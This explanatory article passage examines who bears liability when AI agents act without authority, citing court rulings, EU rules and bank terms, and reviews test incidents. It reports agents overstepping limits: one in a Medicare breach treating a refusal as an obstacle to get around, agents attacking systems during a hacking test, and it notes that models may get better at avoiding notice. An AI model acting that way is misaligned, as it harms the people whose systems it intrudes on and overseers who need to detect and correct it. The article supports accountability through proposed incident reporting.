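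Courts and lawmakers have so far generally rejected companies' attempts to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

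In the most relevant American ruling of 2026, on Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. If other courts extend that reasoning, users will have more freedom to send agents where they like, and may also get more of the blame for what the agents do there. The ruling didn't address who should pay for an agent's mistake.

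It also offers little help with the Medicare breach, where no customer had sent the agent. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. But these laws often require intent, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. A civil claim for carelessness could be easier to make, especially because OpenAI had seen its agents misuse the internet in May, three weeks before the breach.

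In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone or destroys their property or personal data, they can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a person whose agent bought the wrong ticket.

Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for financial losses caused by their agents. The bank has a reasonable argument, since it didn't choose the agent and can't see what the customer asked it to do. But the customer can't inspect the model, and only the agent's maker can fix a fault for everyone who uses it. If customers always pay for the losses, the maker has less reason to prevent mistakes, though it still risks losing those customers.

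The bank's terms may not decide who bears a loss. American law limits what consumers lose when somebody moves their money without authority, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But the protection generally doesn't apply if the customer gave that person the means of access. It isn't clear how this applies to software that has a customer's login and misreads an instruction. A signed mandate or a separate login for the agent would at least show what the customer had allowed.

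### What test agents show about ordinary ones

Three of the four incidents involved agents in tests or training, so we can't infer from them how often a personal agent does something similar. AISI found no clear indication of such behaviour outside testing and warns that its own choices helped cause what it saw. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get.

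That is good evidence that deployed agents are safer, though it comes from the company itself and covers one kind of task. The tasks were also unusual. Most people never ask an agent to break into anything, and about 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

But people do ask for impossible things without knowing it, such as a table at a restaurant that is full. The Medicare agent had a research question that anyone might ask, and it still treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. If a personal agent did the same while logged in to its user's accounts, it could do more to get around the refusal than a visitor to a statistics portal could. The Matplotlib case shows that an agent in ordinary use can also respond badly to a refusal, although this is a single case and the agent's owner apparently supervised it very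 little.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Even if today's personal agents aren't dangerous, later failures may be harder to see if models get better at avoiding notice, and a lack of reported incidents would then be less reassuring than it is now.

Companies have published very little about how often their deployed agents exceed their authority. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that figure doesn't separate training from customers' use, and it can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Even a very low rate could matter. If one task in a million led to a serious unauthorised act, a company's agents handling 50 million tasks a week would commit 50 such acts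 a week.

A useful report would give the number of tasks, the number of unauthorised acts by severity, and how long the company took to notice each act and tell the people affected. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could produce at least part of this from their own records. The published rate would be a minimum, because the companies' monitors would miss some cases and users might never notice others. Outsiders could still use it to compare personal agents, for the first time, with each other or with the human assistants and bank clerks whose work they are starting to do.
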